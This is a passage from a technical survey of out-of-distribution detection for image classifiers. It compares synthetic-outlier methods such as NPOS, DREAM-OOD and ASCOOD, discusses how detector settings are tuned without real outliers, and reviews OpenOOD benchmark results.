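The program picks the few hundred most isolated training examples in each class. Around each of these, it draws about 1,000 random points from a small Gaussian and keeps the one with the greatest neighbour distance. During training, an extra output learns to separate these points from real features. At test time, the detector relies on how closely an image's features match those of the best-matching class and ignores the extra output.

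Tao and colleagues tested NPOS mainly by fine-tuning CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. The known classes were either 100 ImageNet classes or all 1,000. FPR95 treats in-distribution (ID) inputs as the positive class. VOS+ is VOS with the same classification loss as NPOS, so the methods in the last two rows differ only in how they generate outliers.

| Method | 100 classes: FPR95 | 100 classes: AUROC | 1,000 classes: FPR95 | 1,000 classes: AUROC |
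|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 24.7 | 95.8 | 43.6 | 90.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, MSP | 41.9 | 93.0 | 67.3 | 80.6 |
| VOS | 19.2 | 95.7 | 43.2 | 90.9 |
| VOS+ | 15.1 | 96.8 | 41.3 | 91.2 |
| NPOS | 5.8 | 98.7 | 37.9 | 91.2 |

Nearest neighbours give much better outliers than the Gaussian with 100 classes, but with 1,000 classes the advantage shrinks to three points of FPR95 and disappears in AUROC.

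CLIP's pretraining provides much of the detection ability. Before fine-tuning, CLIP missed fewer outliers than the ordinary fine-tuned classifier. Its pretraining images and captions cover far more than the known classes and may well include things like the test outliers.

Tao and colleagues also trained networks from scratch, without this help. NPOS lowered FPR95 from VOS's 27.9% to 10.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 68.2% to 40.8% on CIFAR-100. The AUROC gain on CIFAR-10 was only about a point. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, however, NPOS missed 80% of Places365 scenes, while VOS missed 30%.

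NPOS needs no likelihood cut-off, but it has several other settings, including the spread of the random points and the number of candidates per example. With 600 candidates instead of 1,000, FPR95 rose from 5.8% to 19.3%, and with 1,400 it rose to 10.6%. In several comparisons of settings, the result for the chosen setting matches the main test result of 5.76% exactly, so Tao and colleagues apparently compared settings on the test outliers. Over five repeated runs, FPR95 averaged 7.4%, still far below VOS's 18.3%.

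The artificial outliers are also not always outliers. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a system that learns new classes over time, notes that NPOS can produce points that lie among the training samples. NPOS keeps the most isolated candidates, but nothing ensures that they lie outside the class. An isolated training example may be at the edge of its class, or it may be a rare but normal picture.

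### Images from a diffusion model

A developer can't inspect outliers in feature space to check whether they show something new. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces DREAM-OOD, which turns them into pictures. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a numerical representation of the text.

DREAM-OOD first trains an image network to place each training image's features near Stable Diffusion's representation of its class name, so a hen photograph's features lie near the representation of "hen". Like NPOS, it then picks isolated training examples and draws new points around them. It passes each point to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name, and Stable Diffusion generates a picture that departs from the known class. Du and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures per class, 100,000 in all, and trained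 a ResNet-34 to separate them from the real images by energy.

| Training outliers | ImageNet-100: FPR95 | ImageNet-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP) | 48.1 | 90.0 | 80.2 | 76.5 |
| GAN images | 85.4 | 67.0 | 87.4 | 69.2 |
| VOS | 49.0 | 90.0 | 74.0 | 79.5 |
| NPOS | 44.0 | 89.0 | 46.7 | 85.9 |
| DREAM-OOD | 38.8 | 92.0 | 40.3 | 90.2 |

DREAM-OOD had the best averages on both datasets and lowered classification accuracy by only 0.1 points. Its lead on ImageNet-100 was modest. ReAct, a post-hoc detector that limits unusually large feature values, reached an FPR95 of 41.2% there without outliers or retraining. DREAM-OOD was also much worse than NPOS on textures, where it missed 54% of the outliers and NPOS missed 9%.

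On CIFAR-100, much of the benefit seems to come from Stable Diffusion, regardless of how the points are chosen. When Du and colleagues generated pictures by adding random noise to the representations of the class names, they got an AUROC of 88.8%, against 90.2% for the full method and 76.5% for MSP. On ImageNet-100, however, adding random noise did no better than MSP, so the choice of points matters more there.

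The pictures also need to be close to the known classes. When Du and colleagues generated outliers for ImageNet-100 from the names of the other 900 ImageNet classes, AUROC fell to 87.8%, below that of MSP. Very large random steps from the known classes didn't help either, because the pictures became too different to teach the classifier where a class ends. Very small steps would leave recognisable hens among the outliers.

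Du and colleagues describe the method as needing only the in-distribution data and its class names. Developers need to supply no other data, but Stable Diffusion was trained on five billion captioned images from the web. Those images cover the plants, scenes and textures in the usual tests, so the method still relies on outlier data through the generator's training set. Developers who classify everyday photographs are spared the work of collecting outliers. The method helps less with machine sounds or heartbeat recordings, where no comparable generator may exist.

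### Altering the training images

*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) introduces ASCOOD, which makes outliers from the training images without a separate generator. It targets classifiers that rely on the background. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can learn to recognise the water and confidently label a water scene without a bird as a waterbird. On Waterbirds, the MSP detector had an FPR95 of 60% for outliers with familiar backgrounds and 51% for ordinary outliers.

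ASCOOD tries to destroy the bird and leave the background intact. It computes how strongly each pixel affects the logit of the correct class, $f_y$, and moves the image in that direction:

$$G = \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial x}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha\,G$$

Pixels that matter for the class have large gradients, so they change the most. The developer can also set the smaller gradients to zero, which leaves most of the background unchanged. A simpler version shuffles the important pixels. The developer then trains the network on the altered images as outliers, with a uniform target.

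Regmi argues that these outliers are challenging because the change that destroys the object also raises the logit of the correct class. However, following the gradient is guaranteed to raise the logit only when the change is small, and destroying the object requires a large change.

Choosing the perturbation size $\alpha$ therefore takes the place of collecting outliers. If it is too small, the altered image still shows a bird, and the network learns to be unsure about birds. If it is too large, the image may contain obvious artifacts that the network can memorise, as happened with noise. The right size and the share of pixels to alter both depend on the dataset. Early in training, the network doesn't yet know which pixels matter, and Regmi notes that the altered images may not be true outliers then.

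ASCOOD rescales every feature vector to the same length to limit overconfidence, whereas the objectosphere loss increases differences in length.

The paper also describes its loss inconsistently. The formula is $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$, which amounts to maximising entropy directly, but the gradient derived from it, $p_k - 1/K$, is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(U\|p)$. The difference matters because maximising entropy directly has little effect on confidently classified outliers, which are the kind this method aims for.

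### Leaving out known classes

Real images can serve as outliers without any new collection if the network treats some of its own classes as unknown. Vyas and colleagues proposed this in 2018. They divide the known classes into groups and train one network per group, each with a different group left out. Each network learns to classify the remaining classes and to give the left-out images higher entropy:

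$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[-\ln p_y(x)] + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; m + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[H(p)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{left out}}[H(p)]\bigr)$$

The second term is zero once the average entropy on left-out images exceeds that on known images by the margin $m$. With a margin of 0.4 and average entropies of 0.3 on left-out images and 0.1 on known images, the term is 0.2. At test time, the detector combines the outputs of all the networks, and each class was among the known classes for most of them.

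These outliers come from the same dataset as the known images, so the network can't tell the two apart by superficial cues such as resolution, compression or style. This is hard to ensure with an outside collection. The outliers also show real objects, and using them requires no generator or estimate of where a class ends.

The approach has several drawbacks. With CIFAR-10 split into five groups of two classes, the developer must train and run five networks, and each learns only eight classes from 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. Every familiar image is also an outlier to one of the networks. If four networks give a dog a top probability of 95% and the fifth, trained without dogs, gives a uniform 12.5%, the average is 78.5%. Averaging therefore makes familiar images look less familiar than they would to a single network.

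Using more groups reduces that effect, but it requires more networks and gives each one fewer kinds of outlier. The outliers already lack variety, since each CIFAR-10 network would train on only two classes of them. Left-out animals and vehicles may help a network detect other animals and vehicles, but they include no house numbers or textures.

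## Tuning without the outliers met in use

A developer who has chosen a loss and found or made some outliers still has to set numbers such as the weight of the outlier loss. Even a small change can matter, as in VOS, where raising this weight from 0.1 to 0.15 lowered AUROC by about six points. The best value is the one that works best on the outliers met in use, but the developer does not have those yet and has to compare candidates on a substitute.

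### What ID data can settle

| Setting | What ID data can show | What needs outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier weight λ | How much classification accuracy drops | Whether detection improves |
| Energy margins | Where the energies of familiar inputs lie | Where the energies of outliers lie |
| Softmax temperature | Whether confidence matches accuracy | Whether the scores separate outliers |
| Transformations for a self-supervised head | Whether the head can learn the task | Whether its error is higher on outliers |
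| Stopping point | When accuracy peaks | When detection peaks |
| Threshold | The false-alarm rate | The share of outliers caught |

If a developer accepts false alarms on 5% of ordinary inputs and has kept 1,000 ID images out of training, the threshold is the 50th-highest OOD score among those images. The true false-alarm rate could easily be 4% or 6%, and with only 100 images it could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Training images are unsuitable because a network is usually more confident on them than on new images, so the threshold would be too low and cause extra false alarms.

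The FPR95 threshold can be set from ID data alone when ID is the positive class, because it only has to accept 95% of ID inputs. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold has to flag 95% of outliers, so setting it requires outlier data.

Accuracy on held-out ID images sets an upper limit on λ, but it can't show which value below that limit is best, since λ = 0 always meets it. Small drops in accuracy are also hard to measure. Fine-tuning with OE lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.1 points, or one image in a thousand.

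Setting aside some of the training outliers for validation doesn't solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier using images of house numbers as outliers. Validation on house numbers would have made it look almost perfect, although it missed most unfamiliar photographs.

### How published methods chose their settings

Lee and colleagues tried all 126 combinations of 21 outlier weights from 0 to 2, two batch sizes and three learning rates. They picked the combination with the lowest detection error on 1,000 images from the relevant outlier dataset, and reported the best test result for each method.

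Hendrycks and colleagues say they trained and tuned a new network for each test distribution, but their tables list a single classification accuracy for each training setup, which is more consistent with one shared network. Either way, the tuning images came from the same sources as the test outliers, so the results show how well the method works for someone who already knows what the outliers look like.

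Zhang and colleagues write that four other methods were tuned on test samples: ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector, G-ODIN and OpenGAN. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features are from the class averages. G-ODIN changes how ODIN's network computes its confidence, and OpenGAN uses a GAN's discriminator as the detector. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues repeat the claim only for ODIN and OpenGAN. The claim is doubtful for G-ODIN, because Hsu and colleagues designed it in 2020 specifically to free ODIN from tuning on OOD data.

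For OE, Hendrycks and colleagues kept the test outliers out of the choice. They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and required the effect on accuracy to be negligible. They made their validation outliers from noise or from ID images:

- images of uniform random noise
- the pixel-by-pixel average of two ID images, using either the arithmetic or the geometric mean
- ID images cut into 16 patches and reassembled in random order
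- ID images with speckle noise
- ID images with shifted and reordered colour channels
- ID images with some or all colour channels inverted

These descriptions cover only images, so it is unclear what kind of validation text was used to choose the value of 1.0. There is also a small overlap between validation and test data, because uniform noise closely resembles the Gaussian noise in the test sets. This overlap does not affect the results on photographs.

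Hendrycks and colleagues relied on artificial outliers here, even though they had found noisy images useless as training outliers. Training adjusts millions of weights, enough for the network to memorise a noise pattern as a shortcut. Tuning λ adjusts a single number, so it can't teach the network such a shortcut, though a poor set of validation outliers can still lead to the wrong value.

*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) picks the settings with the highest AUROC on the validation images supplied with OpenOOD v1.5. It tries 80 combinations of two settings for its own method but only three values for the post-hoc detector ReAct. A wider search gives a method more chances to fit any features that the validation and test outliers share.

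By contrast, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) chooses the best setting separately for each type of outlier it evaluates, such as skin images with ink marks. The paper compares up to 695 settings per model for one nearest-neighbour detector. The results show the best each detector can do. A hospital that didn't know which marks to expect couldn't choose its settings this way.

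### Separate classes for training, tuning and testing

OpenOOD v1.5 gives each role its own outliers. The splits for three of its benchmarks are as follows:

| Known classes | Training outliers | Validation outliers | Near test outliers | Far test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 597 ImageNet classes | 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | CIFAR-100, other Tiny ImageNet classes | MNIST, SVHN, textures, Places365 |
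| ImageNet-200 | The other 800 ImageNet classes | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, rest of OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | None | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, rest of OpenImage-O |

OpenImage-O is a varied set of web photographs. SSB-hard and NINCO contain object categories that detectors find hard to tell from ImageNet's own.

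Zhang and colleagues built the training outliers for CIFAR from the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove 203 classes related to CIFAR's. They provide no training outliers for the full ImageNet benchmark because they found it hard to collect images that don't overlap with the test data.

The benchmark also sets aside ID images for validation. For CIFAR-10, it takes 1,000 of the 10,000 official test images and tests on the other 9,000. OpenOOD automatically searches for the settings for post-hoc methods that give the best validation AUROC. For training-time methods, Zhang and colleagues used the original settings whenever possible, so any tuning on test-like outliers in the original papers can carry over into the benchmark.

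OpenOOD's developers admit that the overlap between training and test classes in the benchmark's first version "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

Version 1.5 removes that overlap, but its validation outliers still come from the same source as one of the test sets. That test set is Tiny ImageNet (near-OOD) for CIFAR and OpenImage-O (far-OOD) for ImageNet. Tuning may therefore favour near outliers on CIFAR and far outliers on ImageNet.

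### Do self-supervised heads avoid the problem?

A rotation head has no outlier weight to tune, but its developer still has to choose the transformations, the weight of the rotation loss, the balance between the class term and the rotation error in the score, and when to stop training. Weighting the two terms equally, as the score's formula does, is only one option.

ID data can rule out bad transformations. If the head identifies which of four rotations was applied to held-out ID images only 25% of the time, it does no better than chance, and its error can't help detection. High accuracy is less informative, because the head may predict the rotation of unfamiliar objects just as well, and testing for that requires outliers.

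Outliers may also have influenced the OpenOOD results through the choice of stopping point. Zhang and colleagues write that they used "these validation samples", which include both ID and OOD images, to select the best version of each network saved during training. They mention no exception for rotation heads. If they followed this rule for every method, validation outliers helped decide which rotation network the benchmark tested, even though no outliers entered its loss.

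A developer can avoid this dependence by stopping training at a fixed epoch or at the highest ID accuracy. The rotation head then needs no outliers, although its detection may not be at its best when training stops.

### How much the choice of tuning outliers matters

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tested how much detector results depend on the outliers used for tuning. They tuned several post-hoc detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD and measured FPR95 on each test set. On both networks they tried, a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18, changing the tuning set changed the results enough to reorder the detectors, so a developer's choice of tuning images could change which detector appears best.

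#### Tuning on held-out classes

Their remedy takes tuning outliers from the training data, as follows:

1. Choose $M$ of the known classes at random and hold them out.
2. Train a new network on the remaining classes. Images of the held-out classes are now outliers for this network.
3. Draw several balanced tuning sets, each with images from the remaining classes and the held-out ones.
4. Repeat with other random choices of classes.
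5. Find the detector settings with the best average result over all the networks and tuning sets.
6. Use those settings with the original network, which knows all the classes.

With $N$ networks and $S$ tuning sets for each, the quantity to maximise is

$$\bar{A}(\phi) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i,\,j}\mathrm{AUROC}_{ij}(\phi)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the detector's settings, $i$ runs over the networks and $j$ over each network's tuning sets. Averaging matters because a single split can be misleading. If the only held-out class is trucks, the tuning favours settings that separate trucks from automobiles.

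Vyas and colleagues also held out known classes, but they trained on them as outliers and kept all the networks for use. Here the developer uses the held-out images only to choose the settings, then discards the extra networks.

As Mondal and colleagues write the algorithm, it takes the ID images in the tuning sets from the network's training data. Images kept out of training would be safer, because some of the apparent separation may otherwise come from the network's extra confidence on images it has already seen.

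#### Noise and adversarial images as alternatives

Mondal and colleagues compared held-out classes with two cheaper kinds of tuning outlier. The first was pure Gaussian noise. The second was adversarial images, which are ID images with a small change to every pixel that raises the classification loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The 2018 paper on the Mahalanobis detector used adversarial images for tuning, although they were later described as untried in OOD detection. An adversarial picture of a dog still shows a dog, so tuning on such images can favour settings that flag known classes as unfamiliar.

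All five detectors in the comparison are post-hoc. ReAct caps large feature values, and ASH removes small ones. VRA does both and also raises intermediate values. PLF reshapes the features with a more general piecewise linear function. KNN measures the distance to the $K$-th nearest training example.

The table shows test AUROCs averaged over five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200, and ImageNet-1K with two different networks.

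| Detector | Settings to tune | Gaussian noise | Adversarial images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| ASH | 1 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| KNN | 1 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| VRA | 3 | 78.5 | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| PLF | 7 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 84.9 |

When a detector has only one setting to tune, held-out classes and adversarial images work about equally well as tuning outliers. Held-out classes do better by 1.2 points with three settings and by 2.9 points with seven. A detector with more settings can adapt more closely to the peculiarities of its tuning outliers, so realistic outliers matter more.

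Gaussian noise is the least reliable choice for tuning. On CIFAR-100, PLF tuned on noise had an average AUROC of 68%, compared with 81% when tuned on held-out classes. Its AUROC on handwritten digits was 52%, close to guessing. Noise can give poor results even when only one setting is tuned. For KNN on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, noise gave 71%, while both alternatives gave 83%.

In Mondal and colleagues' table for ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, held-out classes gave PLF the best AUROC on only three of the five outlier sets, though they write that it did so on all five. Noise did better on textures and slightly better on OpenImage-O.

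The way they chose the noise level may also have put noise at a disadvantage. They tried three levels and compared the tuned detector's AUROC on fresh noise of the same level. This favours the noise that is easiest to detect, from which the detector probably learns least about difficult outliers. They chose the size of the adversarial change in the same way.

#### Comparison with real validation outliers

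Mondal and colleagues also compared their settings with those tuned on OpenOOD's real validation outliers. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the five detectors.

| Benchmark | Test outliers | Real validation outliers | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 81.1 | 80.8 |
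| ImageNet-200 | Near | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 93.2 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 94.0 | 92.3 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that their method can replace real tuning outliers "without an appreciable performance loss". That is fair for near outliers and for CIFAR, but on far outliers for the two ImageNet benchmarks, all five detectors did worse when tuned with held-out classes. The largest loss was 3.4 points, for PLF on ImageNet-1K.

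There are two plausible reasons. Held-out classes resemble the known ones, so they mainly tune a detector for near outliers. In addition, the real validation outliers for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, one of the far-OOD test sets, so tuning on them may have inflated the far-OOD results. If so, doing without real outliers lowers performance less than it appears to in the table.

#### How many classes to hold out

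Holding out too few classes captures little of the variety of possible outliers, but holding out too many produces a network that differs greatly from the one in use. Mondal and colleagues tried between 1 and 5 classes for CIFAR-10, 5 to 40 for CIFAR-100, 10 to 40 for ImageNet-200 and 50 to 300 for ImageNet-1K. They chose the number that gave the tuned detector the highest AUROC on newly drawn tuning sets.

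This rule has the same weakness as the choice of noise level. Each number of held-out classes creates a different test, so a high score may only mean that the test was easy. On ImageNet-200, the rule picked 10 held-out classes for ASH, KNN and PLF. For each of these detectors, that number gave the lowest or joint-lowest average AUROC on the real test outliers, and the best alternative scored about one point higher.

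The choice made little difference for most detectors. PLF was more sensitive, and its average on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 ranged from 85.1% to 87.3%. A developer could reasonably fix the number in advance, at perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the classes, instead of searching for it.

Training the extra networks takes the most compute. CIFAR-10 needed 50 of them, one for each of ten random splits at five different numbers of held-out classes. CIFAR-100 needed 80, ImageNet-200 needed 12, and ImageNet-1K needed 30 for each network type. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that the method would take a lot of compute for large language models or for networks that label every pixel of an image.

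### Imitating outliers without retraining

A developer can avoid the extra networks by altering the existing network's output. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) do this in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* for FOLD, a post-hoc detector that measures how sharply the energy curves as the features change. This curvature tends to be greater for outliers. FOLD first divides each feature vector $h$ by $\|h\|^\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ was close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.2 on ImageNet.

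To choose $\alpha$, the program takes a held-out ID image and removes the logit of its correct class. For example, if a picture of a dog has logits of 8 for dog, 3 for cat and 2 for horse, its top probability is 99%. Removing the dog logit lowers the top probability to 73%, and the output looks like that of a network never trained on dogs. The program picks the $\alpha$ that best separates the original outputs from the altered ones, averaged over the classes.

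This took almost no computing time and worked fairly well:

| Known classes | AUROC, manual α | AUROC, automatic α |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.9 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| ImageNet-1K | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Average | 87.2 | 86.2 |

When Park and colleagues combined FOLD with ReAct, the automatic choice lowered AUROC by more, from 88.0% to 83.9% on ImageNet-1K. A value that is nearly optimal on one benchmark can therefore be far from optimal on another.

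*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports closer agreement for LogitGap, a post-hoc detector that compares the highest logit with some of the others. Its one setting, $N$, determines how many logits it uses. The value chosen on synthetic outliers closely matched the value chosen on several real outlier sets. The best $N$ was 19 for 100 ImageNet classes and 195 for all 1,000, and setting $N$ to 20% of the number of classes also worked consistently well. With a rule like this, a developer may not need outliers for tuning.

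Removing a logit is less suitable for choosing the outlier weight λ, which affects how the network responds to unfamiliar images. The altered output still comes from an ordinary picture of a dog, whose features are familiar to the network.

### What held-out classes would cost for the outlier weight

Mondal and colleagues studied only post-hoc detectors, so using their remedy to choose λ is an extension of their idea, not something they tested. The cost is quite different. A post-hoc detector can try hundreds of settings on the same trained networks, so three class splits need three extra networks however many settings there are. Every new value of λ requires more training. Five values and three splits therefore need

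$$5 \times 3 = 15 \text{ training runs}$$

followed by a final run on all the classes with the chosen value.

Fine-tuning makes this cheaper. In the OE schedule for CIFAR, ordinary training takes 100 epochs and fine-tuning takes 10. The five values of λ can share one ordinary network per split, so the search takes

$$3 \times (100 + 5 \times 10) = 450 \text{ epochs}$$

instead of 1,500 for 15 runs from scratch. Losses with more settings are much more expensive. Three values each for λ and the two energy margins make 27 combinations, and three splits turn those into 81 runs.

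The training outliers need no further filtering if the developer has already removed all the known classes from them. If dogs are held out for validation, for example, the earlier filter has already removed dogs from the training outliers, so dogs are new to the network. If the filter missed many dogs, the validation would reward the network for recognising outliers it had trained on.

The best λ for eight classes may still differ from the best λ for ten. Detection of held-out classes is also a poor guide to detection of far outliers, and some losses improve one while worsening the other.

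### A procedure for choosing the settings

The first two steps need no outliers beyond those used in training. The first is to train a network with each of a few values of λ chosen in advance, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The second is to discard any network that loses more accuracy on held-out ID images than is acceptable for the application. How to choose among the remaining networks depends on how many validation outliers are available.

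#### Many validation outliers

"Many" means at least several hundred images from each of several sources. It is better to divide them by source, so that tuning uses different sources from training and the final test. Splitting one collection at random would leave the same kinds of images on both sides.

A practitioner can choose λ by calculating the AUROC for each tuning source separately and taking the value with the highest average. Pooling all the images would let the largest source dominate. The lowest AUROC also needs checking, because a good average can hide a source on which detection has collapsed. The practitioner can then set the chosen network's threshold from the OOD scores of held-out ID images and use the validation outliers to estimate what share of outliers it catches.

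#### A few validation outliers

A handful of real outliers can reveal a serious failure, but it can't reliably rank two networks with similar scores. With 1,000 ID images and 50 outliers, an AUROC of about 90% has a standard error of roughly three points, compared with 0.7 points for 1,000 outliers. Testing both networks on the same images usually reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, but a one-point lead on 50 outliers is still weak evidence that one network is better.

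It is better to choose λ on held-out classes and save the real outliers for a check. If the chosen network detects them clearly worse than an ordinary classifier does, that is a reason to reject it and try the next-best value. Training on these outliers as well would spoil the check, because it would then measure how well the network has memorised them.

#### No validation outliers

Held-out classes are preferable for tuning if there is enough compute for the 15 runs. The artificial images from the OE experiments, such as scrambled patches and inverted colours, can serve as an additional rough check on far outliers. Noise should not be the only outlier data used for tuning.

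If that is impractical, a published value can serve as a starting point. OE used λ = 0.5 for all five of its main image datasets, from house numbers to scenes, so this is a reasonable default for fine-tuning with a similar loss. A method with few settings is also sensible, since each extra setting tuned on unrealistic outliers adds more opportunity for a poor choice. The threshold can still be set from ID data, but the share of outliers it catches will remain unknown until real ones arrive.

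## Testing whether retraining was worth it

Retraining is worthwhile only if it improves detection more than using a better score with the original network would. A fair test therefore compares the retrained network with the best post-hoc detector as well as with MSP. It must also measure how retraining affects the classifier's accuracy and its handling of familiar but difficult images.

### Near outliers

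OpenOOD v1.5 allows such a comparison. For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with every method and averaged the results over three training runs. OE's training outliers came from classes that do not appear in the tests. The table shows AUROCs on near-OOD data.

| Method | Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 88.0 | 80.3 | 83.3 |
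| Best post-hoc detector | None | 90.6 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Rotation head | None | 92.7 | 76.4 | 81.6 |
| VOS | Artificial | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| NPOS | Artificial | 89.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| OE | Real images | 94.8 | 88.3 | 84.8 |

The best post-hoc detector is KNN on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit on CIFAR-100, and MSP with an adjusted softmax temperature on ImageNet-200. Choosing the best detector from the test results slightly favours the post-hoc methods, but OE still beats them by about four points on CIFAR-10, seven on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet-200.

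The rotation head improves detection with ten classes but worsens it with a hundred or more. This is likely because a head trained on a hundred kinds of object learns to orient so many shapes that it can orient most unfamiliar objects too. VOS and NPOS do much worse here than in their own papers. VOS stays within a point of MSP on all three datasets, and NPOS falls below MSP on two.

Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's large lead on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between its training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Both come from ImageNet, although their classes differ. Because the score averages the two test sets, a 16-point gain on Tiny ImageNet alone would account for the whole eight-point gain over MSP. That is plausible, since in the OE paper the method raised a CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images by only 0.3 points.

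On ImageNet-200, the training outliers come from the same source as the known classes, so the network can't tell the two groups apart by photographic style. OE then beats MSP by only 1.5 points, which is probably a better guide to how much it helps detect new classes in familiar-looking pictures.

Suitable outliers also don't guarantee good detection. MCD, which trains two output branches to disagree on outliers, used the same images as OE but reached only 77.1% on CIFAR-100, below MSP. MixOE reached 81.0%.

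### Far outliers

On far outliers, OE loses most of its advantage:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 77.8 | 90.1 |
| Best post-hoc detector | 93.5 | 82.9 | 93.9 |
| VOS | 90.8 | 81.3 | 91.0 |
| LogitNorm | 96.7 | 81.5 | 93.0 |
| OE | 96.0 | 81.4 | 89.0 |

LogitNorm needs no outlier data. It divides the logit vector by its length before computing the classification loss, so the network can't lower the loss just by making all its logits larger. This small change matches or beats OE on far outliers for all three datasets.

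On far outliers for ImageNet-200, OE scores below even MSP and almost five points below the post-hoc detector ASH. NPOS reaches 94.5% on these outliers, although it is the weakest method in the near-OOD table for this dataset. A developer would therefore choose OE after testing only on near outliers, but NPOS or ASH after testing only on far ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. The ImageNet-200 result fits this conclusion, because the training outliers there are pictures of objects, while the far-OOD tests include textures and close-ups of plants.

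### What retraining costs

Changes in classification accuracy are mostly small. The table shows the difference from an ordinary network in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation head | +0.3 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| VOS | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| OE | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| CSI | −3.9 | −15.7 | – |

OE's drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is hardly larger than the variation between training runs, but accuracy drops on all three datasets, so OE probably does reduce it. CSI loses too much accuracy for most uses. NPOS has no accuracy figure because it trains the network without a final classification layer.

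Computing time is no great obstacle on small datasets. Yang and colleagues, who built the first version of OpenOOD, measured the combined training and testing time for CIFAR-100 on two consumer graphics cards. OE took 2.3 hours and VOS took 9.6 hours.

Extra computation at test time can matter more than extra training, because it recurs with every input. OE changes only the network's weights, so scoring an image by MSP takes no longer than before. Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on ImageNet pictures and found that some, including the rotation head, KNN and ASH, could be orders of magnitude slower than the simplest scores.

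### A thousand classes

Zhang and colleagues did not run OE on the full ImageNet benchmark because they lacked clean training outliers. They add that no method of this kind had shown success at that scale.

Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) met the same difficulty in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*. They trained ImageNet classifiers with a version of the objectosphere loss, using scenes from Places as outliers, and trained a Places classifier using ImageNet images as outliers. They had to remove the classes that appear in both datasets. Changing the training helped less at this scale, and ODIN, a post-hoc detector, gave the best results whichever loss they used. They tuned the post-hoc detectors on Gaussian noise, so tuning on realistic images might have widened those detectors' lead.

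In Shen and colleagues' later tests on the full ImageNet, OE also did worse than a post-hoc detector, but RecOE did better than both. Outliers can therefore help with a thousand classes, though there is still little evidence that ordinary OE helps at that scale.

Of the methods Zhang and colleagues did test on the full ImageNet, the rotation head reached 76.5% on near outliers and 90.0% on far ones, while ASH reached 78.2% and 95.7% without retraining. Each figure comes from a single network.

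### When bad outliers reverse the result

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues reported a near-OOD AUROC of 76.4% for OE on CIFAR-10, ten points below MSP, and concluded that extra data "seems not necessary". In v1.5, by contrast, OE is almost seven points above MSP.

One difference is that Yang and colleagues used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers, without removing images of the known classes. They did remove such images from the test set, discarding 1,207 of 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 2,502 for CIFAR-100. If the training images overlapped as much, about an eighth to a quarter of the outliers showed things the classifier was supposed to recognise. The unfiltered set also contained the same classes as one of the near-OOD tests, which should have made that test easier for OE.

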